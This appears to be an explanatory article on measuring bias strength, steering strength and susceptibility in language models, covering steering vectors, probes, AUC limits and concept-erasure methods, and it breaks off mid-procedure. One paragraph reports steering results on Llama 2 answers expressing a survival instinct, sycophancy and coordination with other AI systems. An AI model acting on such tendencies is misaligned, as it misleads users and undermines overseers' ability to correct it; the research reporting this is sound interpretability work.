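# Estimating steering strength and susceptibility in language models from their internal states

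## What do bias strength, steering strength and susceptibility mean?

Researchers use bias strength, steering strength and susceptibility to describe why a language model, a program that predicts text, produces one output rather than another. Bias strength is how far a model leans toward an answer or a concept before anything pushes it. Steering strength is the size of the push a researcher applies to the numbers inside the model while it runs, and susceptibility is how much the output changes per unit of push. Two models can give the same answer equally often but react very differently to the same push. Researchers therefore can't determine these quantities by counting answers alone, and most estimates start from the model's internal states.

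### From tokens to log-odds

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes the vector as a workspace shared by the parts of the network, where each part reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back. The vector entering a layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers added. This running sum is called the residual stream, and a hidden state is its value for one token after a given layer.

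The model also keeps one fixed vector for every token in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it multiplies the last hidden state, number by number, with each of these fixed vectors and sums the products. Each sum is a score for one token, its logit. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which turns the scores into probabilities. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole step as

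$$\Pr(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y)\right),$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the final hidden state for the text $x$ and $\gamma(y)$ is the fixed vector of the token $y$.

When only two answers matter, the total cancels. The ratio of their probabilities is *e* raised to the difference of their logits, so the difference of logits is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds for short. Log-odds of 0 mean even odds. Log-odds of 1 mean odds of about 2.7 to 1, or 73%, and log-odds of −3 mean about 1 to 20, or 5%. (If the model also gives some probability to other tokens, these percentages are shares of what the two answers hold between them.)

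### Concepts as directions

A hidden state with a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and it can lie far along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an input that scores high on "tallness", "pyramid", "peak" and perhaps "Matterhorn", each with its own direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models encode concepts in this way. In its best-known illustration, which comes from word vectors, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as if one direction stood for gender.

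*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak one, in which some do. The strong version looks false because researchers have found that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that the numbers in two-digit additions can lie on a spiral. Many cases support the weak version, but it is hard to refute, and finding a linear direction for one concept does not show that another concept has one. Even the accuracy of word-vector arithmetic varies with the test. GloVe, an older set of word vectors, reached 75% on one collection of analogies but fell below 30% on a larger one.

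The definition of the concept matters too. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, simple linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation must specify the model, the place in the network, the definition of the concept and the dataset to be testable.

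"Concept X has a direction" is also ambiguous, which matters for measuring bias and susceptibility. It can mean that the examples of X share a small subspace, that a linear classifier can read X from the hidden state, or that adding a vector changes X in the output. Steering relies on the third claim. A theoretical result unites the three, but only for the last layer and under a suitable choice of geometry. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

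### Building a steering vector and adding it

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built a vector from a single pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate". They recorded a model's hidden states for each prompt at one layer and subtracted those for "Hate" from those for "Love". When they added this vector to the hidden states during a new run, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

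One pair is a noisy basis, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over many pairs. Each pair repeated one multiple-choice question and differed only in the final letter: one text ended with the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the answer that does not. The researchers recorded the hidden state at that letter and took the average difference,

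$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right).$$

Subtraction removes what the two texts have in common, and averaging reduces the effect of peculiarities in individual questions. The result is a difference-of-means vector, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means.

Steering then replaces a hidden state $h$ by

$$h + \alpha v,$$

where the multiplier $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with an average of (2, 5) over the texts that show the behaviour and (1, 1) over the others. The steering vector is (1, 4). At $\alpha = 0.5$ a hidden state of (3, 2) becomes (3.5, 4), and a negative $\alpha$ moves it the other way. The weights of the model stay as they were.

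A value of the multiplier $\alpha$ means little without the length of $v$, because doubling $v$ and halving $\alpha$ adds the same vector. Turner and colleagues typically used multipliers below 15. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, used values up to 200. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, needed a top strength of 4,096 for one model and between 13 and 77 for the others. Studies also differ in where they add the vector: at every position of the prompt, at every position after it, or only at the last token. So the raw multipliers of two papers are rarely comparable.

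### A line with two constants

The output needs a scale as well. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, use the logit of the answer that shows the target behaviour minus the logit of the answer that does not, and call this the model's propensity. It is the log-odds between the two answers. They prefer it to a probability because softmax bends the relation between hidden states and output, whereas logits stay closer to a straight line. Near zero push, then,

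$$m(\alpha) = b + s\,\alpha.$$

Here $m(\alpha)$ is the propensity at steering strength $\alpha$. The constant $b$ is the bias strength, which is the propensity when $\alpha = 0$. The slope $s$ is the susceptibility to this vector, usually called steerability in the steering literature.

The equation is exact in one simple case. Suppose the researcher adds the vector to the final hidden state, just before the model compares it with the fixed token vectors $\gamma_{+}$ and $\gamma_{-}$ of the two answers, and suppose nothing rescales the sum. Then

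$$m(\alpha) = (\gamma_{+}-\gamma_{-})^{\top}(h+\alpha v) = \underbrace{(\gamma_{+}-\gamma_{-})^{\top}h}_{b} + \alpha\,\underbrace{(\gamma_{+}-\gamma_{-})^{\top}v}_{s}.$$

Bias strength, $b$, measures how well the hidden state, $h$, already lines up with the difference between the answers, and susceptibility, $s$, measures how well the steering vector does. The prompt affects $b$ through $h$ but does not affect $s$. Real models are more complicated, because they normalise the hidden state before the comparison, and any layers above the point of steering respond to the added vector. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) still treats the final readout as approximately linear in the added direction. This approximation holds only locally, and the response levels off at large $\alpha$. In practice, $s$ also depends on the prompt. Tan and colleagues found that it varied widely between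 inputs and was negative for some.

Two invented models show why both constants matter. Model A has $b = -3$ and $s = 0.5$, and Model B has $b = -0.5$ and $s = 0.1$.

| Steering strength | A: log-odds | A: probability of target | B: log-odds | B: probability of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 5% | −0.5 | 38% |
| 5 | −0.5 | 38% | 0.0 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.0 | 50% | 0.1 | 52% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 88% | 0.5 | 62% |

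Even odds require $\alpha = -b/s$, which is 6 for model A and 5 for model B. These thresholds are close even though A starts with a strong lean against the target and moves easily, while B starts almost undecided and hardly moves, so the threshold alone does not show how the models differ. At $\alpha = 10$, the probability of the target is 88% for A and 62% for B.

Probabilities can also obscure the difference. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 increases the target probability by 2.8 percentage points in A and by 2.4 in B, although A's susceptibility is five times as large. This is because a given change in log-odds changes the probability much less near 5% than near 40%. Susceptibility measured in percentage points therefore depends partly on the bias.

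A measurement at a single steering strength has the same problem, because it gives one equation for two unknowns. Even odds at $\alpha = 6$ fit model A, but they also fit a model with $b = -0.6$ and $s = 0.1$. A second measurement at $\alpha = 0$ gives $b$ directly. Pinto encountered a related problem when comparing how strongly the same vector acts in ordinary chat and in an agent, a model that works through a task with tools. In all five cases that the analysis could score, the ratio of the two effects was above 1 at one steering strength and below 1 at another, so whether the agent setting "amplified" the steering depended on the strength used.

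Published studies mostly report the slope. Tan and colleagues measured the average propensity at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used the same definition on six models and 38 datasets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also reports the propensity with steering minus the propensity without it, which in the linear range is $s\alpha$ because $b$ cancels. Leaving out $b$ makes sense for judging a steering vector, but without it we can't tell much about the steered model's final propensity. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises additive steering for ignoring how much of the behaviour the model already shows, so that the same $\alpha$ produces different final levels in different contexts.

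The two constants occur in different combinations in real models. Panickssery and colleagues published the average probability of the target answer for Llama 2 13B Chat at multipliers of −1, 0 and 1. The values were 28%, 35% and 63% for answers that express a survival instinct, and 56%, 63% and 60% for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. In log-odds, the survival answers have a bias of about −0.6 and a slope of about 0.7, so the model leaned away from them without steering, and the vector had a considerable effect. The sycophantic answers have a bias of about +0.5 and a slope of only 0.08, so the model already leaned toward them and the vector changed little. These figures are rough, because the log-odds of an average probability differ from the average of the log-odds, and three points are too few to establish a linear relationship. For example, the effect was uneven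 for answers in favour of coordinating with other AI systems, which rose from 22% to 39% with the vector added but fell only to 20% with it subtracted.

The bias $b$ in this equation depends on both the model and the prompt. In the same experiment, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's text) that asked for short-sighted choices raised the probability of such choices from 49% to 81% without any steering vector. One can treat this change as a new value of $b$ or as the effect of a different kind of steering.

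### Names that are not standard

None of these names has a settled meaning. "Bias strength" is a convenient label for $b$, and "bias" can also mean social prejudice or a constant inside a network. "Susceptibility" can mean sensitivity to a steering vector, to a passage in the context or to another speaker's opinion, and the units differ each time. A "plasticity coefficient" is a susceptibility fitted as a single constant and treated as a property of the model, for instance in equations for how far other speakers move its answers. Any number reported under these names needs to come with the push, output scale and prompts used to measure it.

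Susceptibility has a less closely related meaning in singular learning theory, which studies a network through the shape of its training loss around the learned weights. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the first-order change in the expected value of a quantity tied to one component of the network when a small share of other text, such as computer code, is mixed into the data distribution. The paper estimates this change by sampling weights near the trained ones, without retraining the model. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extends the method and uses "propensity" for how strongly a given pattern in the data accounts for one token following another. "Plasticity" often means a network's capacity to keep learning from further training, whereas the susceptibility in $m(\alpha) = b + s\alpha$ concerns a model whose weights stay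 fixed.

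## What can a probe show about a model's existing bias?

When two answers compete for the next token, a researcher can read the bias strength $b$ directly from the logits. But many biases have no such pair of answers. For example, a model may represent a job applicant as female, or a request as needing a web search, without any single token that expresses it. For these cases, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the model's hidden states.

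### Training and testing a probe

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes to read what a user's request demands before the model begins to answer. Each request had three yes-or-no properties: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs some calculation or comparison, and whether it changes anything in the world (booking a flight does, looking one up doesn't). The procedure is typical:

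1. The researchers collected 1,600 training requests and labelled each for the three properties.
2. They chose the last token of the prompt. In these models a hidden state can draw only on the text up to its own token, so the last one has access to the whole request.
3. They ran the model once per request, recorded that token's hidden state at every layer, and rescaled the numbers to a common mean and spread.
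4. They fitted a logistic regression for each property at each layer.
5. They picked the best layer for each property on 160 further requests, and only then measured accuracy on 920 test requests.

Logistic regression gives a hidden state $h$ the score $z = w^{\top}h + c$ and converts this score to a probability, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

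The best layer to probe varies. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, it was layer 14 for outside information, 7 for calculation and 16 for changes to the world. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, averaged the hidden states over all tokens of a sentence and probed every layer of two small models for gender, race, religion and age. When only some of the sentences mentioned the attribute, layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight cases, and the last layer was never best. This would make sense if the probe mostly detects words such as "woman", since the hidden states in early layers still closely reflect the individual words.

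A probe can score well by recognising near-copies of its training examples, so these must be kept out of the test data. Hai and Li therefore kept "the man works as a doctor" and "the woman works as a doctor" in the same set, and Choo and colleagues reserved five whole subject areas for testing.

The usual measure for a yes-or-no label is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two positives score 2.1 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.9 and −1.0, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75.

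### Why a high score is not a bias strength

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged, so it can't measure how strong a leaning is.

The raw score $z$ estimates the log-odds of the researcher's label, whereas bias strength is the log-odds of the model's answer. The model computes its log-odds from its last hidden state and the token vectors of the two answers. The probe computes $z$ from a hidden state and $w$, which need not point in the same direction as the difference between those token vectors. The size of $z$ is also partly arbitrary. When a probe separates the training examples perfectly, longer weights always fit a little better and only the penalty limits their length, so halving the penalty gives larger scores for the same model.

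A probe can also read information from a model's internal states that the model's behaviour doesn't reflect. Choo and colleagues asked the models to classify the same 920 requests in words, after four worked examples. Llama 3.1 8B got all three properties right for 68% of the requests, against 94% for the probes. In 30% of cases the probes were right and the verbal answer was wrong, and the reverse happened in under 4%. Three other models showed gaps of 25 to 38 percentage points. Some of this gap probably arises because the probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the prompt contained four. Even so, the probes' accuracy was not enough to predict the models' verbal answers.

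### Has the probe read the property or learned it?

A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a logistic regression on it has more weights than Choo and colleagues had training examples. Such a probe can usually fit even random labels. Testing on held-out data reveals most of this overfitting, but a flexible probe may still do well partly because it learned the task itself during training. Researchers studying grammar in language models encountered this problem first, and three remedies were published between 2019 and 2021.

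Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, which give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The hidden states can't contain this labelling, so a probe that predicts it well must have memorised it. The difference between accuracy on the real task and on the control task shows how much of the score can't be explained by memorisation.

Voita and Titov's 2020 minimum description length measure accounts for how much effort a probe needs to learn the labels. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The sender trains a probe on the first batch of labels, uses its predictions to encode the next batch, then retrains on both and continues. Better predictions give shorter codes, so a probe that needs many examples before it predicts well produces longer codes for the early batches. Without the hidden states, a thousand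 evenly split yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits to send. If the hidden states reduce this to 250 bits, the compression is 4.

*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) applied this measure to a bias in versions of BERT, an early language model, trained to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. Such models tend to answer "yes" when the second sentence only repeats words from the first. Debiasing methods shift training toward examples where this shortcut fails. The probe predicted from the hidden state whether every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first.

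| Hidden states from | Probe accuracy | Compression | Score on misleading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random representations | 60% | 1.4 | – |
| BERT before task training | 77% | 1.9 | – |
| BERT after ordinary task training | 89% | 3.2 | 39% |
| BERT after one of the strongest debiasing methods | 94% | 4.8 | 75% |

Debiasing nearly doubled the score on a test where word overlap is misleading, but it also made overlap easier for a probe to detect in the hidden states. If probe accuracy were used to measure bias, the debiased model would rank as the most biased. The top row shows that even a probe on random representations scored ten points above chance.

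Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, took a Bayesian route. They scored a hidden-state representation and a type of probe together, by the probability that this pair gives to the observed labels, averaged over all settings of the probe that seem plausible in advance:

$$p(\text{labels} \mid h, P) = \int p(\text{labels} \mid f)\; p(f \mid h, P)\, df,$$

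where $P$ is the type of probe and $f$ its outputs. Too simple a probe gives the labels a low probability everywhere. Too flexible a probe could have produced almost any labels, so it gives little probability to these particular ones. Across 28 tasks, random representations never beat trained ones on this measure. The best type of probe varied with the task and the representation, and even a linear probe was sometimes flexible enough to overfit. The common habit of fixing a linear probe in advance therefore isn't automatically the cautious choice.

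More recent work on large models tends to keep the probe simple and to put the effort into the test data.

### Surface words

A probe may also succeed because particular words give away the label, which can be detected without the model. Choo and colleagues trained three classifiers on the text alone. One counted words and word pairs, another added fragments of words, and the third used E5, a separate model that turns a sentence into a vector. These classifiers got all three properties right for 83% to 86% of the test requests. The probes got 93% to 95%, a much smaller improvement over these classifiers than over guessing.

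The researchers then built 220 requests whose wording points to the wrong label. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", gives the number of cables it lists, and asks for that number. The title suggests checking a live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. GPT-5 wrote the candidates, and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled them independently and rejected unclear ones.

On these requests, the best text-only classifier's accuracy fell to 39% and the probes' fell to between 58% and 62%. So the hidden states contain something about the request that the text-only classifiers miss. But the probes lost about a third of their accuracy, which means they also depended heavily on surface cues. The loss varied by property. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the property under attack was 97% for changes to the world, 73% for outside information and 67% for calculation, where chance is 50%. On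 an ordinary test set, all three had been 97% or higher.

### When a linear bias probe has to fail

Conversely, a weak probe does not show that a model has no bias. Hai and Li worked out when a probe must be weak regardless of what the model contains.

They assume that a share $p$ of the texts carries a marker of the group, such as "woman" or "Muslim", and that the rest are neutral. (They write $\alpha$ for this share and $s$ for the separation below. The letters $p$ and $d$ avoid confusion with steering strength and susceptibility.) The hidden states of marked texts form two clouds of the same bell-curve shape, one per group. The separation $d$ is the distance between their centres in units of their spread. Neutral texts form a third cloud halfway between them. The best AUC that any probe can reach is then

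$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max} = p^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2p(1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \frac{(1-p)^2}{2},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $x$. The three terms follow from the definition of the AUC. Draw one text from each group. With probability $p^2$ both carry a marker, and their scores differ by $d$ on average. With probability $2p(1-p)$ only one does, and the average difference is $d/2$. Otherwise both are neutral and the comparison is a coin toss.

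| Separation $d$ | All texts marked | 30% marked | 10% marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.581 | 0.527 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.647 | 0.551 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.722 | 0.581 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.755 | 0.595 |

An AUC of about 0.76 can come from weakly separated groups when every text carries a marker, or from almost perfectly separated groups when only 30% of the texts do. An AUC of 0.581 is just as ambiguous. When every text carries a marker, separations of 4 and 40 both give an AUC of almost 1, so AUC can't rank models either.

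Sample size sets a second limit. If the hidden states contain nothing about the group, the AUC on $n$ held-out texts still scatters around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{3n}$. A real signal has to rise above this noise. For weak signals, the smallest share of marked texts that a test can detect is

$$p^{*} \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta}+z_{1-\beta})}{d\,\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted rate of false alarms, $\beta$ the accepted rate of misses, and $z_q$ the point below which a share $q$ of the normal curve lies. With 5% false alarms and 20% misses the bracket is about 2.5. At $d = 1$ and 300 texts, $p^{*}$ is then about 29%, and halving it takes four times as many texts. A larger separation helps only up to a point. Above $d \approx 6$, an audit of 300 texts needs 5% to 6% marked texts even to succeed half the time. These figures assume the best possible probe.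 In simulations, probes that had to learn from data needed 2 to 2.5 times the share. Below the limit, Hai and Li argue, the honest report is "underpowered" and not "unbiased".

A third loss arises when bias and meaning are entangled. Suppose the texts also vary in some other respect, such as profession, along a direction whose cosine with the bias direction is $\rho$, and let $\eta$ be the size of this variation relative to the ordinary noise. When all texts carry a marker, the best probe reaches

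$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{1-\frac{\rho^2\eta^2}{1+\eta^2}}\right), \quad\text{and a probe along the bias direction itself only}\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho^2\eta^2)}}\right).$$

With $d = 3$, $\rho = 0.6$ and $\eta = 3$, the best probe's score falls only from 0.98 to 0.96, because the probe can tilt away from the disturbing direction. The score of the probe along the bias direction falls to 0.85. In this model, that direction is the difference between the two group means, which is also how most steering vectors are calculated. Methods that remove one concept from another's subspace try to deal with this overlap. Hai and Li also derive a ceiling for groups that lie on a curved surface, where a linear probe measures the straight line through the surface and misses part of the distance along it. They could test this ceiling properly only on artificial data.

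The test on real models used BERT, Qwen2.5-7B and four sizes of GPT-2, with 680 marked and 680 neutral sentences for each of gender, race, religion and age. With only marked sentences, all 24 combinations of model and attribute gave an AUC of 1.000, although the estimated separations ranged from 8 to 40. With 30% marked and 300 sentences, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, just under the predicted ceiling of 0.755. Across all shares of marked sentences, the formula's median error was 0.015.

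This agreement is less striking than it sounds, because the researchers introduced much of the dilution themselves by giving the neutral sentences random labels, and because the prediction hardly depends on $d$ at such large separations. The separations also roughly halved when another model paraphrased the sentences. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B, the separation fell from 8.3 to 2.8.

The AUC of 1.000 may not indicate bias, since any competent model must represent "man" and "woman" differently. A side experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring bias in the ordinary sense. Hai and Li applied the gender probe, which was trained on sentences with explicit gender markers, to sentences that mention a profession and no gender. It separated mostly male professions from mostly female ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87 across the six models, so the direction that distinguishes "man" from "woman"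 also partly sorts professions by stereotype. The sample covers only 16 professions. A new probe trained on these sentences reached 1.0, but the same profession appears to have occurred in both training and test sentences, so the probe may simply have recognised the professions. A control task with shuffled stereotype labels would show whether it did.

### Probes for the model's own answers

Using the model's answers as labels can also tie a probe more closely to behaviour. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) did this to test whether chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a model write out its reasoning before it answers, reduces gender bias. The multiple-choice questions offered a stereotyped answer, an anti-stereotyped one and "unknown", which was always correct.

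In the answers the effect was mixed. On BBQ, a standard collection of bias questions, Llama 3 8B chose "unknown" 43% of the time without written reasoning and 76% with it, and its stereotyped answers fell from 40% to 15%. On another collection, StereoSet, the lead of stereotyped over anti-stereotyped answers grew from 15 to 20 percentage points. (For the Qwen models, the paper's own tables disagree. They put Qwen2.5-7B's "unknown" rate on BBQ with reasoning at 97% in one place and 55% in another.)

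The researchers then trained probes, which are small neural networks, on hidden states from four layers of three Qwen-family models to predict which kind of answer the model had chosen. Fidelity, their term for how often the probe's prediction matched the model's choice, was 90% to 100% without reasoning and 62% to 87% with it for Qwen2.5-7B on StereoSet. For Qwen2.5-32B on CrowS-Pairs, another dataset, fidelity was higher with reasoning at all four layers. Because most probes had high fidelity both with and without reasoning, Pearman and colleagues conclude that gender bias remains embedded in the hidden states and that written reasoning corrects it only superficially.

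The probe results are limited evidence of a model's existing bias. On BBQ, Qwen2.5-7B answered "unknown" to 98.4% of the test questions without reasoning, so always guessing "unknown" gives a fidelity of 98.4%, higher than the 91.8% reached by the probe at layer 8. On StereoSet, a constant guess gets 80% without reasoning and 74% with it, and the test set has only about 40 questions. A more basic problem is that, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers appended the model's answer to the prompt and read the hidden state at the answer itself. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting the appended answer, regardless of what the model leaned toward beforehand. The paper acknowledges possible leakage. Fidelity measures how predictable the answers are, so a model that rarely stereotypes can score as high as one that often does.

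To test for a bias that exists before the answer, a researcher has to probe the hidden state at that stage, as Choo and colleagues did, and compare the probe with a constant guess and a text-only classifier. If the probe beats both, it can show that the bias is readable at that layer and token, in texts like those tested, with a known error rate. If it doesn't, the result is evidence of absence only if the test had enough marked texts to detect a bias large enough to matter. Neither result gives a value for $b$, and only an intervention on the hidden states can show whether the model uses what the probe reads.

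## How are the subspaces of different concepts separated?

Researchers build probes and steering vectors from contrasting texts, and texts that differ in one concept usually differ in others. Suppose a researcher collects formal and informal messages to find a direction for formality. If 80% of the formal messages and 30% of the informal ones are also polite, the difference between the two groups' mean activations contains the whole step from informal to formal plus half of the step from impolite to polite (assuming the two steps add up). Steering with this vector then changes both properties, and a researcher who measures only formality won't notice the change in politeness.

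Balancing the dataset so that polite messages are equally common among the formal and informal examples prevents this kind of mixing. It doesn't help when the model itself represents formality and politeness along overlapping directions. Removing that overlap gives a cleaner vector but hides part of how the model responds. A method that uses only the hidden states from one dataset can't distinguish an imbalance in the data from an overlap in the model.

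### A table of cross-effects

To keep track of the mixing, a researcher can fill in a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\text{change in the read-out of concept } j}{\text{length of the push along concept } i}.$$

The diagonal entries are ordinary susceptibilities, and the off-diagonal entries are cross-effects, one kind of side effect. The read-out can be a probe's score, a log-odds value or a rating.

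In the simplest case, the researcher reads each concept along a direction of length 1, in the same layer as the push. Then $S_{ij}$ is the cosine of the angle between the directions for concepts $i$ and $j$. For example, if $u_1 = (1, 0)$ and $u_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, the cosine is 0.6. A push of 5 along $u_1$ changes the hidden state by (5, 0), so the first read-out increases by 5 and the second by 0.6 × 5 = 3.

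Subtracting the part of $u_1$ that lies along $u_2$ removes this cross-effect and gives $u_1 - 0.6\,u_2 = (0.64, -0.48)$. This vector has length 0.8, so dividing it by 0.8 gives the unit vector (0.8, −0.6). A push of 5 along this unit vector changes the hidden state by (4, −3). The first read-out moves by 4 and the second by 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0.

| Push of 5 along | First read-out | Second read-out |
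|---|---|---|
| First direction, $u_1$ | 5 | 3 |
| Second direction, $u_2$ | 3 | 5 |
| First direction without the shared part | 4 | 0 |

The measured susceptibility to the first concept has fallen from 1 to 0.8, although the model is unchanged, because part of the new vector's length goes to keeping the second read-out constant. For a cosine $\rho$, the susceptibility falls to $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 0.98 at a cosine of 0.2 but only 0.44 at 0.9. Without the rescaling, it is $1-\rho^2$, or 0.64 in the example, so three studies of the same model could report 1, 0.8 and 0.64.

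Moving the first read-out by 5 without changing the second takes a push of length 6.25. That push is $7.8u_1 - 4.7u_2$. So when steering vectors overlap, their weights in a sum don't show how far each concept moves.

Cleaning the second direction in the same way gives (0, 1), and the two cleaned directions have a cosine of −0.6. To avoid cross-effects, a push must be perpendicular to the other concept's read-out, but not necessarily to that concept's push.

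### Erasing a concept

Erasure methods change the hidden states so that a linear predictor can't recover one concept, and the researcher then estimates the other concept's direction from what remains. An early version is iterative null-space projection (Ravfogel et al., 2020). It trains a linear classifier for the unwanted concept, then removes the part of every hidden state that lies along the classifier's weights. This projects the states onto the classifier's null space, the set of directions that don't affect its output. The method repeats both steps on the altered states until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

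The method assumes that a few such directions carry everything a linear classifier could use. Its weakness is that each round also deletes whatever else the model stores along that direction. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Only the first number differs between texts with and without the concept, by 1 on average. The best linear classifier weights the two numbers (1, −0.8), because the second helps to cancel noise in the first. Removing that direction leaves some of the concept behind, so a second round is necessary, and it deletes the rest of the hidden state.

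LEACE, a later method by Belrose and colleagues, avoids this by a single calculation. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, restate the theorem behind it: a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the hidden state has zero covariance with the concept label. For a yes-or-no concept this means that the two groups have the same average hidden state. Many maps of the form $Ah + b$ achieve this, and LEACE picks the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by the average squared distance. With $\delta$ for the difference between the group means, $\mu$ for the overall mean and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the hidden states (assumed invertible), the yes-or-no case reduces to

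$$h' = h - \frac{w^{\top}(h-\mu)}{w^{\top}\delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

The map measures the concept along $w$ but subtracts along $\delta$. In the two-number example, it replaces the first number with 0.8 times the second, which is the best linear guess of the first from the second. The average squared change is 0.36. Setting the first number to zero would hide the concept equally well, but the average squared change would be 1. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that this cruder projection, which is common in steering, is as good as LEACE if the hidden states have mean zero and their numbers are uncorrelated with variance 1. The example doesn't meet this condition because its two numbers have a correlation of 0.8.

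LEACE removes only linear information. Suppose a number in the internal state is +1 or −1 equally often in texts with the concept and 0 in all others. Its average is 0 in both groups, so LEACE changes nothing, but its square identifies the concept perfectly. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they could still use this information. LEACE also doesn't separate concepts that are mixed in the data. In the formality dataset, the difference of means for politeness contains some formality, so erasing politeness also erases part of formality. Finally, LEACE needs a good estimate of the covariance, for which Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 samples.

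### Moving one concept onto another

A simple way to try to replace one concept without changing others is to subtract twice the part of the hidden state along the concept direction, which reflects the state to the other side. But the same reflection also turns the second concept into the first. When Gaintseva and colleagues used it to turn horses into motorcycles in the image generator SDXL, prompts for motorcycles stopped producing motorcycles, and the score for how well the images matched the word fell from 70.7 to 52.9.

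Their own method, MidSteer, looks for the map that changes the hidden states least while satisfying

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Ah+b,\; Z_1) = \mathrm{Cov}(h,\; Z_2),$$

where $Z_1$ marks texts with the source concept and $Z_2$ texts with the target. After the change, the source label is related to the hidden states as the target label was before. If $Z_2$ is constant, the right-hand side is zero and the method becomes LEACE. With MidSteer the motorcycle score stayed at 70.7.

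On Llama 2 7B Chat, the researchers tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness and scored four other concepts, including sarcasm and mathematics, from 0 to 10. At a strength of 5, plain steering lowered the average score for these four concepts from 8.46 to 3.11 and slightly raised toxicity, from 0.371 to 0.380. MidSteer kept the average at 8.48 and lowered toxicity to 0.281. The helpfulness score stayed at its unsteered value of 0.117, so the experiment is stronger evidence that MidSteer removes toxicity than that it replaces toxicity with helpfulness.

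MidSteer can't work if the source concept isn't represented linearly at the chosen layer. "Minimal disturbance" refers to the distance between hidden states. A short step in a direction the model is very sensitive to can change the output more than a longer step in another direction, so only testing other concepts can show that the side effects are small.

### Finding a subspace by intervention

The methods so far look for a concept in the hidden states and hope that the model uses it there. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the output. The researcher names a variable that the model might compute, such as the country of a city, and prepares pairs of prompts. One prompt might ask which language people speak in Paris and the other might ask the same about Tokyo. The search then goes as follows:

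1. Run the model on both prompts and record a hidden state from each, $h_{\text{base}}$ for Paris and $h_{\text{source}}$ for Tokyo.
2. Swap only the part that lies in a candidate subspace, using $h' = h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top}R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$. The rows of $R$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace.
3. Continue the Paris run from $h'$ and compare the answer with the one that the hypothesis predicts, here "Japanese".
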